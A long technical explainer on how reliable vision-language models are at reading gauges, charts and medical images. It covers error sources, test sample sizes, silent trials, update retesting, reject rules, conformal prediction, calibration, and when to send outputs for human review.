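Guo and colleagues also found that models tend to fail in the same way. On tasks that at least five models got wrong, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. The design of the tasks explains part of this. If the question is whether a van fits into a parking space, almost any wrong answer will count as a misjudged size. Even so, when one model checks another, it is risky to assume that their errors are independent because they come from different companies.

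### Losing track between the two steps

Some errors seem to arise between perception and reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 200 scenes with an average of 19 shapes each. It counted all the shapes correctly in 96.5% of the scenes. When shown a single shape cut out of each scene and asked whether it was a given kind, such as a parallelogram, it answered correctly 95.9% of the time. But when it had to count the shapes of a given kind in a whole scene, it was right in only 72.0% of the scenes. The researchers attribute most counting errors to models losing track of which shapes they have already counted, rather than to missing or misreading individual shapes.

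These three percentages don't prove it, because small recognition errors add up. If the model recognised each shape with 95.9% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get every shape right in an eight-shape scene only about 72% of the time.

A second experiment provides better evidence. The researchers printed a number above each shape and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose by 6 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and by about 17 points for GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-VL. Shading the shapes helped much less, and grid lines lowered the average score, so the improvement didn't come simply from adding marks. Losing track appears to be a real problem, but numbering the shapes removed only about a fifth of Claude's errors.

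Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, found a similar gap with charts. They tested five small models on each question in three ways: reading two values from a chart, such as 37 and 52, adding two values supplied as text, and giving the sum directly from the chart. In 40% to 76% of the cases where the direct answer was wrong, the model had passed the other two tests on the same question.

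Splitting the work into two requests, one to read the values and one to calculate with them, raised accuracy by 12 to 25 percentage points without training. This probably matters less for large models that reason at length before answering. The gap was also smaller on questions written by people, where it accounted for 23% of one model's errors and 13% of another's.

Having the model write down what it saw also lets a reviewer check for misreadings, which can occur even when the final answer is correct. After Wang and colleagues trained the models to state the facts before answering, 3% to 6% of the models' correct answers about charts still contained a wrong fact. In a different task, a model miscounted one of three groups of objects but still picked the right group as the middle one, so a reviewer who compared only final answers would have missed the mistake.

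### How a model with tools reads a gauge

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, Google DeepMind's robotics model, splits gauge reading into smaller steps, starting by zooming in on the dial. If the needle is 20 pixels long in the photograph and the model marks its tip 5 pixels to one side, the direction is off by 14 degrees, or about 0.5 bar on a dial that spreads 10 bar over 270 degrees. If the needle is 200 pixels long after zooming, the same 5-pixel error changes the direction by only 1.4 degrees, or 0.05 bar. Zooming helps only if the original photograph is sharp enough.

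Next, the model marks points on the enlarged image and runs code to work out proportions. On a round gauge, it marks the centre of the dial, the tip of the needle and the two ends of the scale. A simple program can then calculate the direction from the centre to each of the other points. If the zero mark is at 225 degrees, measured clockwise from the top, and the needle is at 306 degrees, the needle has moved 81 degrees, or 3 bar on the same dial. The model still has to read the numbers and the unit on the dial to convert the proportion into a reading.

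Graesser and Xu report a success rate of 86% for the model on its own and 93% with zooming and code. The previous version, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, scored 23%, and the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 67%. Most of the progress since the previous version therefore came from a better underlying model, and the tools halved the error rate from 14% to 7%. The 98% figure in some press reports doesn't appear in DeepMind's announcement.

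The 93% isn't comparable with the much lower scores of general models on MeasureBench. DeepMind used its own test and didn't say in its announcement how many pictures the test contained or how close a reading had to be to count as correct. A successor followed in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it also reads rulers, linear scales and liquid thermometers, and that it scored highest among the models compared on ten types of instrument.

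### Which errors the tools leave in place

The model can still mark the wrong thing even when code prevents slips in arithmetic and zooming shrinks proportional errors. Many gauge needles, for example, have a short tail on the far side of the centre. If the model marks the tail of the needle in the example above, the angle becomes 261 degrees instead of 81, and the program correctly converts that wrong angle to a pressure of 9.7 bar.

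Errors about depth are also hard to reduce. Guo and colleagues had four models repeat part of their test with tools that let them crop and enlarge the pictures. Total failures fell from 944 to 759, and most kinds of perceptual error became 19% to 23% less common. But models still mistook an overlap in the picture for alignment in real space 101 times, compared with 102 before. Enlarging a flat picture adds no information about distance, so a robot that has to judge distance needs another viewpoint or a depth sensor. The extra steps also occasionally led models to abandon a correct first reading.

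*Vis2State* (2026) describes a system that inspects a picture closely, writes down the relevant facts in a form a program can use, and runs code on them. On visual puzzles, the system corrected 55% of perception errors and 51% of errors in representing the problem or working out its rules, leaving nearly half of each uncorrected.

Sometimes the picture itself is ambiguous, and zooming in cannot resolve it. In *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had models process scanned cognitive tests, including one in which patients draw a clock. They traced 62% of the errors on the clock drawings to unclear drawings, and they judged the model's readings of those to be reasonable.

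Looking again can help, but the second look has to differ from the first. When Liu had Gemini 3.8 Flash read the 96 large grids twice in the same position, both readings missed the same 113 lines, partly because Liu used a setting that makes repeated answers very similar. When the second picture was a copy turned by 90 degrees, the two readings had only 7 missed lines in common. Liu then had the model examine a close-up wherever its two readings disagreed. A line missed in both readings did not trigger a close-up, so the error remained. This method transcribed 86 grids exactly when the second picture was turned, compared with 57 when the model read the same upright picture twice.

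## How much testing justifies using outputs unchecked?

Zooming in and running code reduce a model's errors, but an operator can't tell from a published success rate whether the remaining errors matter at a particular plant. To find out, the operator needs to test the model on the intended task, after first deciding how large an error is tolerable. Suppose a pipe can withstand 3.4 bar and the operator opens a relief valve when the gauge reading reaches 3.2. If a reading is more than 0.2 bar too low, the pressure can pass the pipe's limit before the operator opens the valve, so the tolerance for low readings is 0.2 bar. Readings that are too high only cause the operator to open the valve early, so the operator might tolerate larger errors in that direction.

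The next choice is how to score the test. In an invented example, two models each read 100 gauges. Model A reads 97 of them exactly right and is 4 bar off on the other three, perhaps because it mistook the needle's tail for its tip. Model B is 0.1 bar off on half of the gauges and 0.2 bar off on the rest.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact readings | 97% | 0% |
| Average error | 0.12 bar | 0.15 bar |
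| Readings outside the tolerance | 3% | 0% |
| Worst error | 4 bar | 0.2 bar |

Model A scores better on both exact matching and average error, although it is the only model that could cause an accident here. For the relief valve, the best measure is the share of readings outside the tolerance. The average error suits uses where small errors add up, such as estimating a month's gas consumption. The worst error indicates how bad a failure can be, but it tends to grow with the number of readings, so a short test is likely to understate it.

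Setting the pass mark before testing prevents testers from picking whichever measure looks best afterward. Repeating a test shows whether the result was due to luck. Fu and colleagues ran one configuration of their gauge-video test ten times with Gemini 3 Flash, and the model failed every time.

### Sampling the conditions of use

Test cases should resemble the real ones in lighting, camera, make of instrument and anything else that might affect the reading. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, showed how much the equipment can matter. They ran commercial detection software on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and they counted any score of 23 or more as a flag.

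At that threshold, the software missed 16 (14%) of the 115 cancers that radiologists had found through screening. It was licensed for all three types of machine, but it missed 12 of 33 cancers on Philips machines, compared with 2 of 62 on Siemens machines and 2 of 20 on GE machines. The numbers are small, but a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. Lowering the threshold to 16 for the Philips machines still left 8 of the 33 undetected. A clinic with only Philips machines would have greatly underestimated its own miss rate if it had relied on the overall figure of 14%.

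### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true error rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no errors in n tests would be less than 5%.

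A perfect score on the 62 clocks in the Edinburgh study would show only that the failure rate is below about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one of n trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who report a series of operations without a death. The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If 3,000 error-free gauge readings include only 60 taken at night, the bound on the error rate for night readings is 5%.

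The rule assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a report that they found none.

The number of trials needed depends on how many bad outputs are acceptable. A robot that reads twenty gauges a day takes 7,300 readings a year. If an average of one reading outside the tolerance per year is acceptable, the failure rate has to be below 1 in 7,300. Showing that takes about 22,000 trials without a failure, or three years of readings.

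### When many readings count as one

*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, July 2026) shows what happens when trials aren't independent. The study tested Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini on seven eye charts through their ordinary chat apps. Six of the charts showed 61 copies of the letter E, and the models had to say which way each one pointed. On four of these six charts, every E pointed the same way.

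In its faster reasoning mode, Claude got all 61 letters right on the chart of downward-pointing Es and all 61 wrong on the upward-pointing chart, mostly because it reported those as pointing down. A tester who used only the downward chart and counted each letter as a separate trial would have concluded that the failure rate was below 5%. Each chart was closer to one trial than to 61, because its letters all pointed the same way and were not independent tests.

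Consistency did not indicate accuracy. Gemini in fast mode gave all the letters on a uniform chart the same direction 96% of the time, but it was 43.0% accurate across the charts.

Suppose a tester photographs 50 gauges 60 times each, and the model reads all 3,000 photos correctly. If the model always fails on certain gauge designs, the test contains only 50 independent trials, and the model could still be unable to read as many as 6% of gauges.

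### Settings are part of what is tested

The four models in the eye-chart study also responded very differently to a change of reasoning mode:

| Model | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% |

More reasoning helped Grok and Gemini a lot and made GPT slightly worse. It also raised Grok's median time per chart from 8 seconds to 85, so its 96.6% score doesn't apply to uses that need an answer within ten seconds.

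Accuracy also depended on the instructions. Adding a rule for working out a letter's direction from its spine raised Grok's fast-mode accuracy by 24.9 percentage points and lowered Claude's by 8.3. Through its developer interface, however, Claude scored 98.6% with the rule and 50.1% without it. Those two scores come from an earlier evaluation, and Wasif and colleagues didn't log the exact model version in every session, so different versions may explain part of the contrast.

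A test result applies only to the combination of model version, reasoning mode, instructions and access route that was tested. An operator who changes any of these should treat the changed system as new until a retest shows otherwise.

### Running the system silently first

In a silent trial, the AI system processes real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on its outputs. Researchers compare them with the results of staff working as usual. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* finds that this stage has received less attention than either developing the software or formally testing it on patients. The head of the project behind the review wants silent trials to become mandatory in medicine, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

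Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, describe a silent trial of Google's mammography software that exposed a serious problem. On 115,973 older mammograms, the software had found more cancers than the first human reader, with a similar rate of false alarms. The researchers then ran the silent trial on 9,266 cases at 12 London screening sites in late 2023 and early 2024, using thresholds they had set with data from around 2016.

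After about two weeks, the software was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service, where the first human reader flagged 3.8%. At the other service, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. The researchers had aimed for a gap of at most two percentage points. They raised the thresholds, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while the human rate was 4.7% at both services. The gap at the second service was still 5.3 points, well outside the target.

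The AUC (area under the curve), a common summary measure, did not reveal the problem. It is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy case, and it was 0.98 on both the old data and the new. The software still ranked cases well, but the old threshold now fell in the wrong place. Kelly and colleagues point to newer X-ray machines, a different mix of patients and changes in how the human readers worked.

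Flags are common, so two weeks were enough to notice that there were too many. Missed cancers are much harder to monitor. Screening found only 73 cancers in the whole trial, and the researchers estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 in each group of women.

A silent trial also can't show how people will respond to the outputs. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial can test accuracy, speed and compatibility with local data, but can't directly show whether the software saves pathologists time.

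### Retesting after updates

A new version of a model can be better overall but perform worse at a setting chosen for the older version. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, compared two versions of a program that picks out people who need a tuberculosis test, using X-rays from 2,708 people in Vietnam, 280 of whom had tested positive. The newer version had a slightly higher AUC, 0.78 compared with 0.76.

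However, at the threshold chosen for the old version, specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software does not flag) fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. The new version would have sent 2,138 people for testing instead of 1,568, and found 17 more cases. Raising the threshold from 0.217 to 0.480 made its results almost the same as the old version's. A clinic that installed the update without retesting the software could have overwhelmed its laboratory.

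Updates can also make individual answers wrong while average accuracy improves. Sheng and Lu studied five updates of small text models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026). All five raised average accuracy, but on one set of programming problems, each new version failed 17 to 40 problems that its predecessor had solved. Those numbers may not apply to large vision-language models, but an operator can look for the same effect by comparing old and new answers case by case.

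*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of old cases and on a fresh set with changed inputs. The fixed set shows what the update broke, and the fresh set shows how the system performs under conditions the old cases don't cover.

Waiting for an announced update before retesting may not be enough. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, but a test for safe encoding failed the next. The suspected cause, according to the paper, is an unannounced change in the infrastructure. One failure could also be ordinary variation between outputs, but running the fixed set every week would help distinguish the two causes.

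### Watching for changed inputs

A system can also become less accurate without any update if someone installs a new camera or changes how staff label the images. Monitoring the inputs has the advantage of not requiring the correct answers.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging programs that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Alerts go out when a new scanner model appears or a measurement falls outside its previous range. In one case, the weekly count for a brain-imaging program dropped to zero because someone had changed the label on the scans, so the system no longer sent them to the program.

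Another program, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept crashing on scans from new CT machines. The team traced the crashes to larger images and thinner slices, and stopped sending such scans to the program while developing a new model. These failures were fairly easy to notice because the programs produced no output. Errors are harder to notice when a program accepts the new scans and returns plausible but wrong outlines, so an input alert should also prompt someone to check a sample of outputs.

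Such monitoring is far from routine. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring in radiology as often manual, reactive and ad hoc.

### Failures too rare to test for

One objection is that the most serious failures are too rare to show up in any realistic test. Showing a failure rate below one in a million requires three million trials without a failure, which would take the robot about 410 years at 7,300 readings a year. Strictly, every update would restart the count. Most of the readings would also come from normal operation, rather than being the few near the danger mark that matter most.

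Simulation can supply the missing test cases, because a program can draw millions of gauges with the needle near the danger mark, in glare or behind dirty glass. But a test with no failures puts a limit on the failure rate only for simulated gauges, and all ten models in the MarrBench drawing test did worse on real images than on computer-generated ones. Simulation is therefore more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out.

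Releasing a program in stages limits the damage if the test results were too optimistic. The Mayo team starts with a limited rollout, has volunteer radiologists try the program in their normal work, and then typically releases it fully at one site before others. But staged release doesn't make it possible to measure rare failures. In Utah's acne pilot, the failure rate could still be as high as 3% even if there were no failures among the first 100 patients.

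Another option is to keep some checks permanently. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could read a random selection of the X-rays that AI has labelled normal. If 1 in 1,000 of those labels is wrong, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one error, and 3,000 has a 95% chance. Sampling can reveal that a system has become much worse, but it won't catch most errors.

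Checking every output reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose at most 1 in 100,000 pressure readings may be wrong and go undetected. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing the model alone would take 300,000 trials without failure. Now suppose an electronic pressure transmitter checks every reading. If the model passes 3,000 trials without failure, its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the transmitter then detects all of 300 deliberately wrong readings, it misses fewer than about 1 in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 100,000 after only 3,300 trials, though the confidence that both bounds hold could be as low as 90%.

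This works only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as the model's real ones. That is easier to ensure for a transmitter than for a second model given the same picture, because the second model may make the same errors as the first.

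## Which outputs should be sent for a check?

A pressure transmitter can check every reading because each comparison takes almost no time. A person takes longer and sometimes changes a correct reading into a wrong one. Whether to send an output to a person therefore depends on how likely the output is to be wrong and how good the person is at correcting it.

### What one check is worth

The net benefit of checking one output is:

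p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·M − c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check corrects a wrong output, and L is the loss the correction avoids. The chance of a false override is f, and M is the loss it causes. The loss from running the check, including any delay, is c.

At a hypothetical plant, a wrong reading costs $10,000, whether the model or the reviewer causes it. The reviewer corrects 60% of wrong readings, changes 1% of correct ones to wrong ones, and costs $5 per reading. If 2% of the model's readings are wrong, a check saves an average of $120 through corrections but loses $98 through new errors and $5 for the review, a net gain of $17. If only 0.5% are wrong, a check loses about $75 on average.

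Nearly all the cost comes from false overrides. The formula equals zero when p = (f·M + c)/(d·L + f·M), about 1.7% here. Halving the reviewer's fee barely changes that figure, but halving the rate of false overrides lowers it to 0.9%. A reviewer who never overrode a correct reading would be worth paying even if only 1 reading in 1,000 were wrong.

Choosing which outputs to check can matter even more. Suppose 20 of 1,000 readings are wrong, and 16 of those errors are among the 100 most doubtful readings. Each check in that group gains about $871 on average, because 16% of the readings are wrong. Each check in the other 900 loses about $78 on average. Checking only the 100 most doubtful readings therefore gains about $87,000, compared with $17,000 for checking all 1,000, but those 100 readings are difficult to identify.

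### Chow's rule and the price of fewer errors

C. K. Chow derived the basic rule for machines that read printed characters, publishing it in 1957 and analysing it further in 1970 (both papers are reprinted in Agrawala, 1977, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*). The machine gives each possible answer a probability. It accepts the most probable answer if that probability is at least 1 − t, and otherwise passes the character on for a rescan or manual inspection. If a correct answer carries no penalty, t is the penalty for passing a character on divided by the penalty for an error.

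If a check costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it then makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, because the estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. The threshold can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For instance, checks might cost more at night.

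Chow's rule uses a single cost for sending a case to a reviewer. If that cost covers only the reviewer's $5, the rule is correct only for a perfect reviewer, and it sends every reading with more than a 0.05% chance of being wrong. With the reviewer described above, a check is worthwhile only once that chance reaches 1.7%, which means many of the checks would do more harm than good.

Coverage is the share of cases that a system answers itself. In the plant, sending the doubtful tenth of readings for a check reduces coverage to 90% and lowers the error rate from 2% across all readings to 0.44% among those the system still answers. In the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) recommend plotting accuracy against the share of rejected cases, because either number is easy to improve by worsening the other.

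Chow proved that each further reduction in errors takes more checks than the last. At a threshold of 80%, the next case passed on has a 20% chance of being wrong, so removing one more error takes about five checks. At 99%, it takes about 100. With two possible answers, even the most doubtful case has a 50% chance of being right, so the machine has to pass on at least two cases, on average, to avoid one error.

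All this assumes that the probabilities are right. Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when they are wrong, according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), which proposes a separate threshold for each type of answer.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous inputs, such as a needle hidden by glare, from novel ones, such as a dial unlike any in the training data. Many models learn only to tell known answers apart, so they can give a high probability to an answer about a novel input. A separate program can compare each input with the training data and hold back unfamiliar ones before they reach the model.

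### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a single answer into a range or set of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The operator first has the model read several gauges at known pressures and records how far off each reading is. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) explains that, for n readings and an acceptable miss rate α, the margin around a new reading is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 readings and a miss rate of 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest error.

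If the next reading comes from the same mix of cases as the first 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest.

Suppose the 90th smallest error is 0.2 bar, and the operator must open a relief valve at 3.2 bar. A reading of 2.9 gives a range of 2.7 to 3.1, so it needs no check. A reading of 3.1 gives a range of 2.9 to 3.3, which includes the limit, so a person should check it. For diagnoses, the method produces a set of possible labels, and a clinic could send every scan with more than one label to a radiologist.

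The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though its ranges will be wider, but it holds only on average over all cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that a method can reach 90% by covering every familiar case and failing on every unfamiliar one. If a tenth of the plant's gauges are a new make, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and the guarantee would still hold.

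The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to unchecked outputs. Suppose 600 of 1,000 scans get a single label and go unchecked. The 10% miss rate allows 100 misses, and all of them could be among those 600, so about 17% of the unchecked diagnoses could be wrong. One solution is to calibrate only on cases that pass the filter. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) shows that this restores the guarantee for accepted cases, as long as new cases resemble those used for calibration.

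Coverage guarantees that hold on average often don't hold for every class when the setting changes. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested three families of models that match images to labels, using sketches, damaged images and changed vocabulary. Several refinements of the method for producing sets of possible labels improved average results but did not help the worst-covered classes. Calibrating each class on labelled examples from the new setting did help, but it required many examples and made the sets larger. An operator who installs a new camera should therefore expect to calibrate again.

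Very strict guarantees also require a lot of data. A guaranteed miss rate of 1 in 1,000 needs at least 999 calibration readings, and with exactly 999, the margin is the largest error among them.

### Learning to defer

The output most likely to be wrong isn't always the best one to send to a person. Glare may hide the needle so that a reviewer looking at the same photograph can only guess. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer would correct 5% of wrong readings and spoil 5% of correct ones. A check would then lose $205 on average. If the photograph is clear but the dial is unusual, the model might have only a 5% chance of being wrong, yet a check would gain $350 on average if the reviewer corrects 90% of wrong readings and spoils 1% of correct ones.

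Learning to defer means training software to pass a case to a person when the person is likely to do better. The software learns from past cases that include both the person's answers and the correct ones. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) contrasts this method with the older approach, which applies the same penalty whenever a case is passed on.

The person may also have information that the model lacks. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives the example of a doctor who can consult a patient's medical records, while the AI has only the chest X-ray. At the plant, a reviewer who can walk to the gauge is much better than one who sees only the photograph.

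*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) extends the idea to a team by predicting whether each member would be right about a given case. It trains one predictor for the whole team because there may be too few past decisions to model each person separately. That shortage of data is probably the main practical obstacle. People's performance also changes with fatigue and experience, so records of their past decisions can go out of date.

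### How far can stated confidence be trusted?

All of these methods work better if the model's confidence is informative. A model is well calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Researchers often measure calibration by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly available vision-language models on questions about medical images. They asked each question 20 times and used agreement between the answers as the measure of confidence. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger models weren't consistently better calibrated, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor most other changes to the instructions reliably helped.

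Chow showed that if a system's probabilities are right, an operator can estimate its error rate without knowing any correct answers, by subtracting its average confidence from 100%. Qwen3-VL-32B had an average confidence of 95.4%, which would give an error rate of 4.6%, but its actual error rate was 34.9%.

Rescaling can correct such averages. Platt scaling, for example, uses cases with known answers to fit a curve from confidence to accuracy. When the mid-sized models stated their confidence in words on open-ended questions, Platt scaling cut their average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.04.

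But rescaling confidence scores does little to show which outputs need checking, because it leaves their order unchanged. If a model states 95% confidence in every answer and is right 65% of the time, replacing every 95% with 65% makes it perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which answers are wrong. On questions with fixed answer choices, the mid-sized models' confidence scores ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 52% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Byun and colleagues improved the ranking by an average of 5.3 percentage points across all eight models and both question types by adding a score for whether the answer was grounded in the image.

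*Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) found similar overconfidence in six models tested on 4,102 images, nearly all of them brain scans. The models' average stated confidence when wrong ranged from 82% to 97%. Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate, at 67%, but also the most confident when wrong. The medically trained MedGemma-4B was slightly more confident in its errors than the general model it came from. The test also included 70 photographs and noise images, and the models correctly declined to answer in 37% to 75% of those cases.

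Some image classifiers are underconfident instead, which wastes reviewers' time. In *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), MedCLIP was right on 79% of one set of chest X-rays with an average confidence of 50%. BioMedCLIP was overconfident on another set, averaging 79% confidence but getting only 50% right.

Training can make a model's confidence scores more useful. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained two models to give confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. After this training, MedGemma made a recommendation in about 74 of every 100 cases on one medical benchmark, and 71 were right. Qwen2 made a recommendation in about 47, and 45 were right. Both had an error rate of about 4% on the cases they answered, but Qwen2 left about twice as many cases for a person.

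A single confidence score also doesn't show whether the doubt is about perception or reasoning. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) trained models to report confidence in each separately, and calibration improved across thirteen benchmarks. When a model reads a gauge, low visual confidence would suggest taking another photograph, and low reasoning confidence would suggest redoing the arithmetic.

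However, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that such scores may depend little on the particular attempt. When the researchers varied parts of a model's written working, its visual confidence stayed nearly the same in 64% to 73% of cases. After the *VL-Calibration* training, the figure was 70% to 79%. Such confidence may identify difficult questions, but it is less likely to distinguish good from bad readings of the same gauge.

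A model's confidence should also fall when the image gets worse. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that it falls too little when the model gets poorer evidence, such as fewer frames of a video. A confidence threshold chosen on clean images can then let through too many errors when the lens is dirty.

Most of this evidence comes from fairly small, open models. Larger commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra may be better calibrated, but an operator would have to measure that on the intended task.

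### Repeated runs

Another way to find doubtful outputs is to run the model several times and see whether the answers agree. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) compared this with other signals in *The Cost of Reasoning*. They scored how well each signal ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. These are results for two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one of which reasons at length before answering:

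| Signal | Maths with pictures, direct answer | Maths with pictures, with reasoning | Pet breeds, direct answer | Pet breeds, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty in the words of the answer (token entropy) | 0.41 | −0.06 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Model asked whether its answer is correct | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Agreement among ten runs | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

Reasoning made the first signal almost useless because the model had usually reached its final answer while reasoning. Once it has written that an object is 3 inches long, it is very likely to answer "3 inches", even if the true length is 2 inches. Welch and colleagues tested this explanation on another set of questions by hiding the answer wherever it appeared in the written reasoning. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48 with no change in the answers.

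They recommend agreement between runs for models that reason. The maths results support this, but on pet breeds the score for agreement fell by more than half. Recognising a breed is almost entirely a perception task, and gauge reading also depends heavily on perception, so the maths result may not apply to gauges. Ten runs also use about ten times as much computing, but they can run at the same time, so they need not take ten times as long.

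Repeating a run can't expose an error that recurs every time, as with Liu's upright grids. It helps to vary something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the image crop or the wording of the prompt. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that averaging confidence over reworded instructions consistently reduced calibration error in robots that turn images and instructions into movements.

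Asking a model to check its own work has a similar weakness. In the ActiveVision test, Zhang and colleagues found that models often missed failures in the image-processing code they had written. Noticing those failures required the same visual skill the models lacked.

### A second model, a second sensor and physical limits

Shared errors reduce the value of a second model. Suppose each of two models misreads 60 of 1,000 gauges, and a person checks every gauge on which the models disagree. The calculation below shows how much value is lost in the worst case, in which the models always give the same wrong reading when both misread a gauge.

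If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on about 3.6 gauges. They disagree on about 113 and agree on 887, and 0.4% of the agreed readings are wrong. That is well below the 1.7% error rate at which the reviewer in the earlier example becomes worth paying, so the plant can use them without a further check.

Now suppose glare causes half of each model's errors and affects both models on the same 30 gauges. The other errors are independent and coincide on about one more gauge. The models agree on 942 readings, of which about 31, or 3.3%, are wrong. Undetected errors have increased almost ninefold although neither model has become less accurate, so even the agreed readings are now worth sending to the reviewer.

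Models tend to fail for the same reasons, so an operator should measure how much their errors overlap by running both models on the same test cases. The overlap is the second model's error rate on the gauges that the first one misread. In this example, that rate is about 6% if the errors are independent and 52% with the shared glare.

A second sensor usually shares fewer causes of error. Glare doesn't affect a pressure transmitter, although a blocked connection to the pipe could make both the transmitter and the gauge read incorrectly. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) shows that if each instrument has its own conformal range, the overlap of the two ranges misses the true value at most as often as their two miss rates added together. The overlap of two 95% ranges therefore contains the true pressure at least 90% of the time, even if the instruments' errors are related. If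 the ranges don't overlap, at least one of them is wrong and someone should investigate.

Physics and arithmetic set limits that no correct reading can break. If a pump delivers at most 60 cubic metres an hour into a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres, the level can rise by at most 10 centimetres a minute. If the reading jumps by half a metre in a minute, either it is wrong or water is also entering from another source. The same approach works for a scanned invoice whose items don't add up to the total.

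Such rules miss most plausible errors, but they cost so little that they can still save money. Suppose a rule gets only 10% of wrong readings corrected, spoils 1 in 10,000 correct ones and costs almost nothing. At an error rate of 0.5%, where the human reviewer lost $75 per check, the rule gains about $4. It should flag only impossible readings, because an unusual one may be correct, as when a pipe bursts. For the same reason, a flagged reading should be investigated and stay in the record.

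### Confident errors

A threshold on confidence can't catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. In the brain-scan test, 67.0% of Gemma-4-12B's answers were right and 33.0% were wrong with a stated confidence of at least 80%, so practically all of its errors were above that level. A hospital that sent every answer below 80% confidence to a radiologist would have caught almost none of them. For four of the six models, at least 98% of errors would have gone unchecked, and the lowest figure was 73%, for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

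Raising the threshold wouldn't have helped much. Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 96.8% when it was wrong, and its calibration error implies an average of at most about 98% when it was right. A threshold high enough to catch most errors would probably also send most correct answers for checking.

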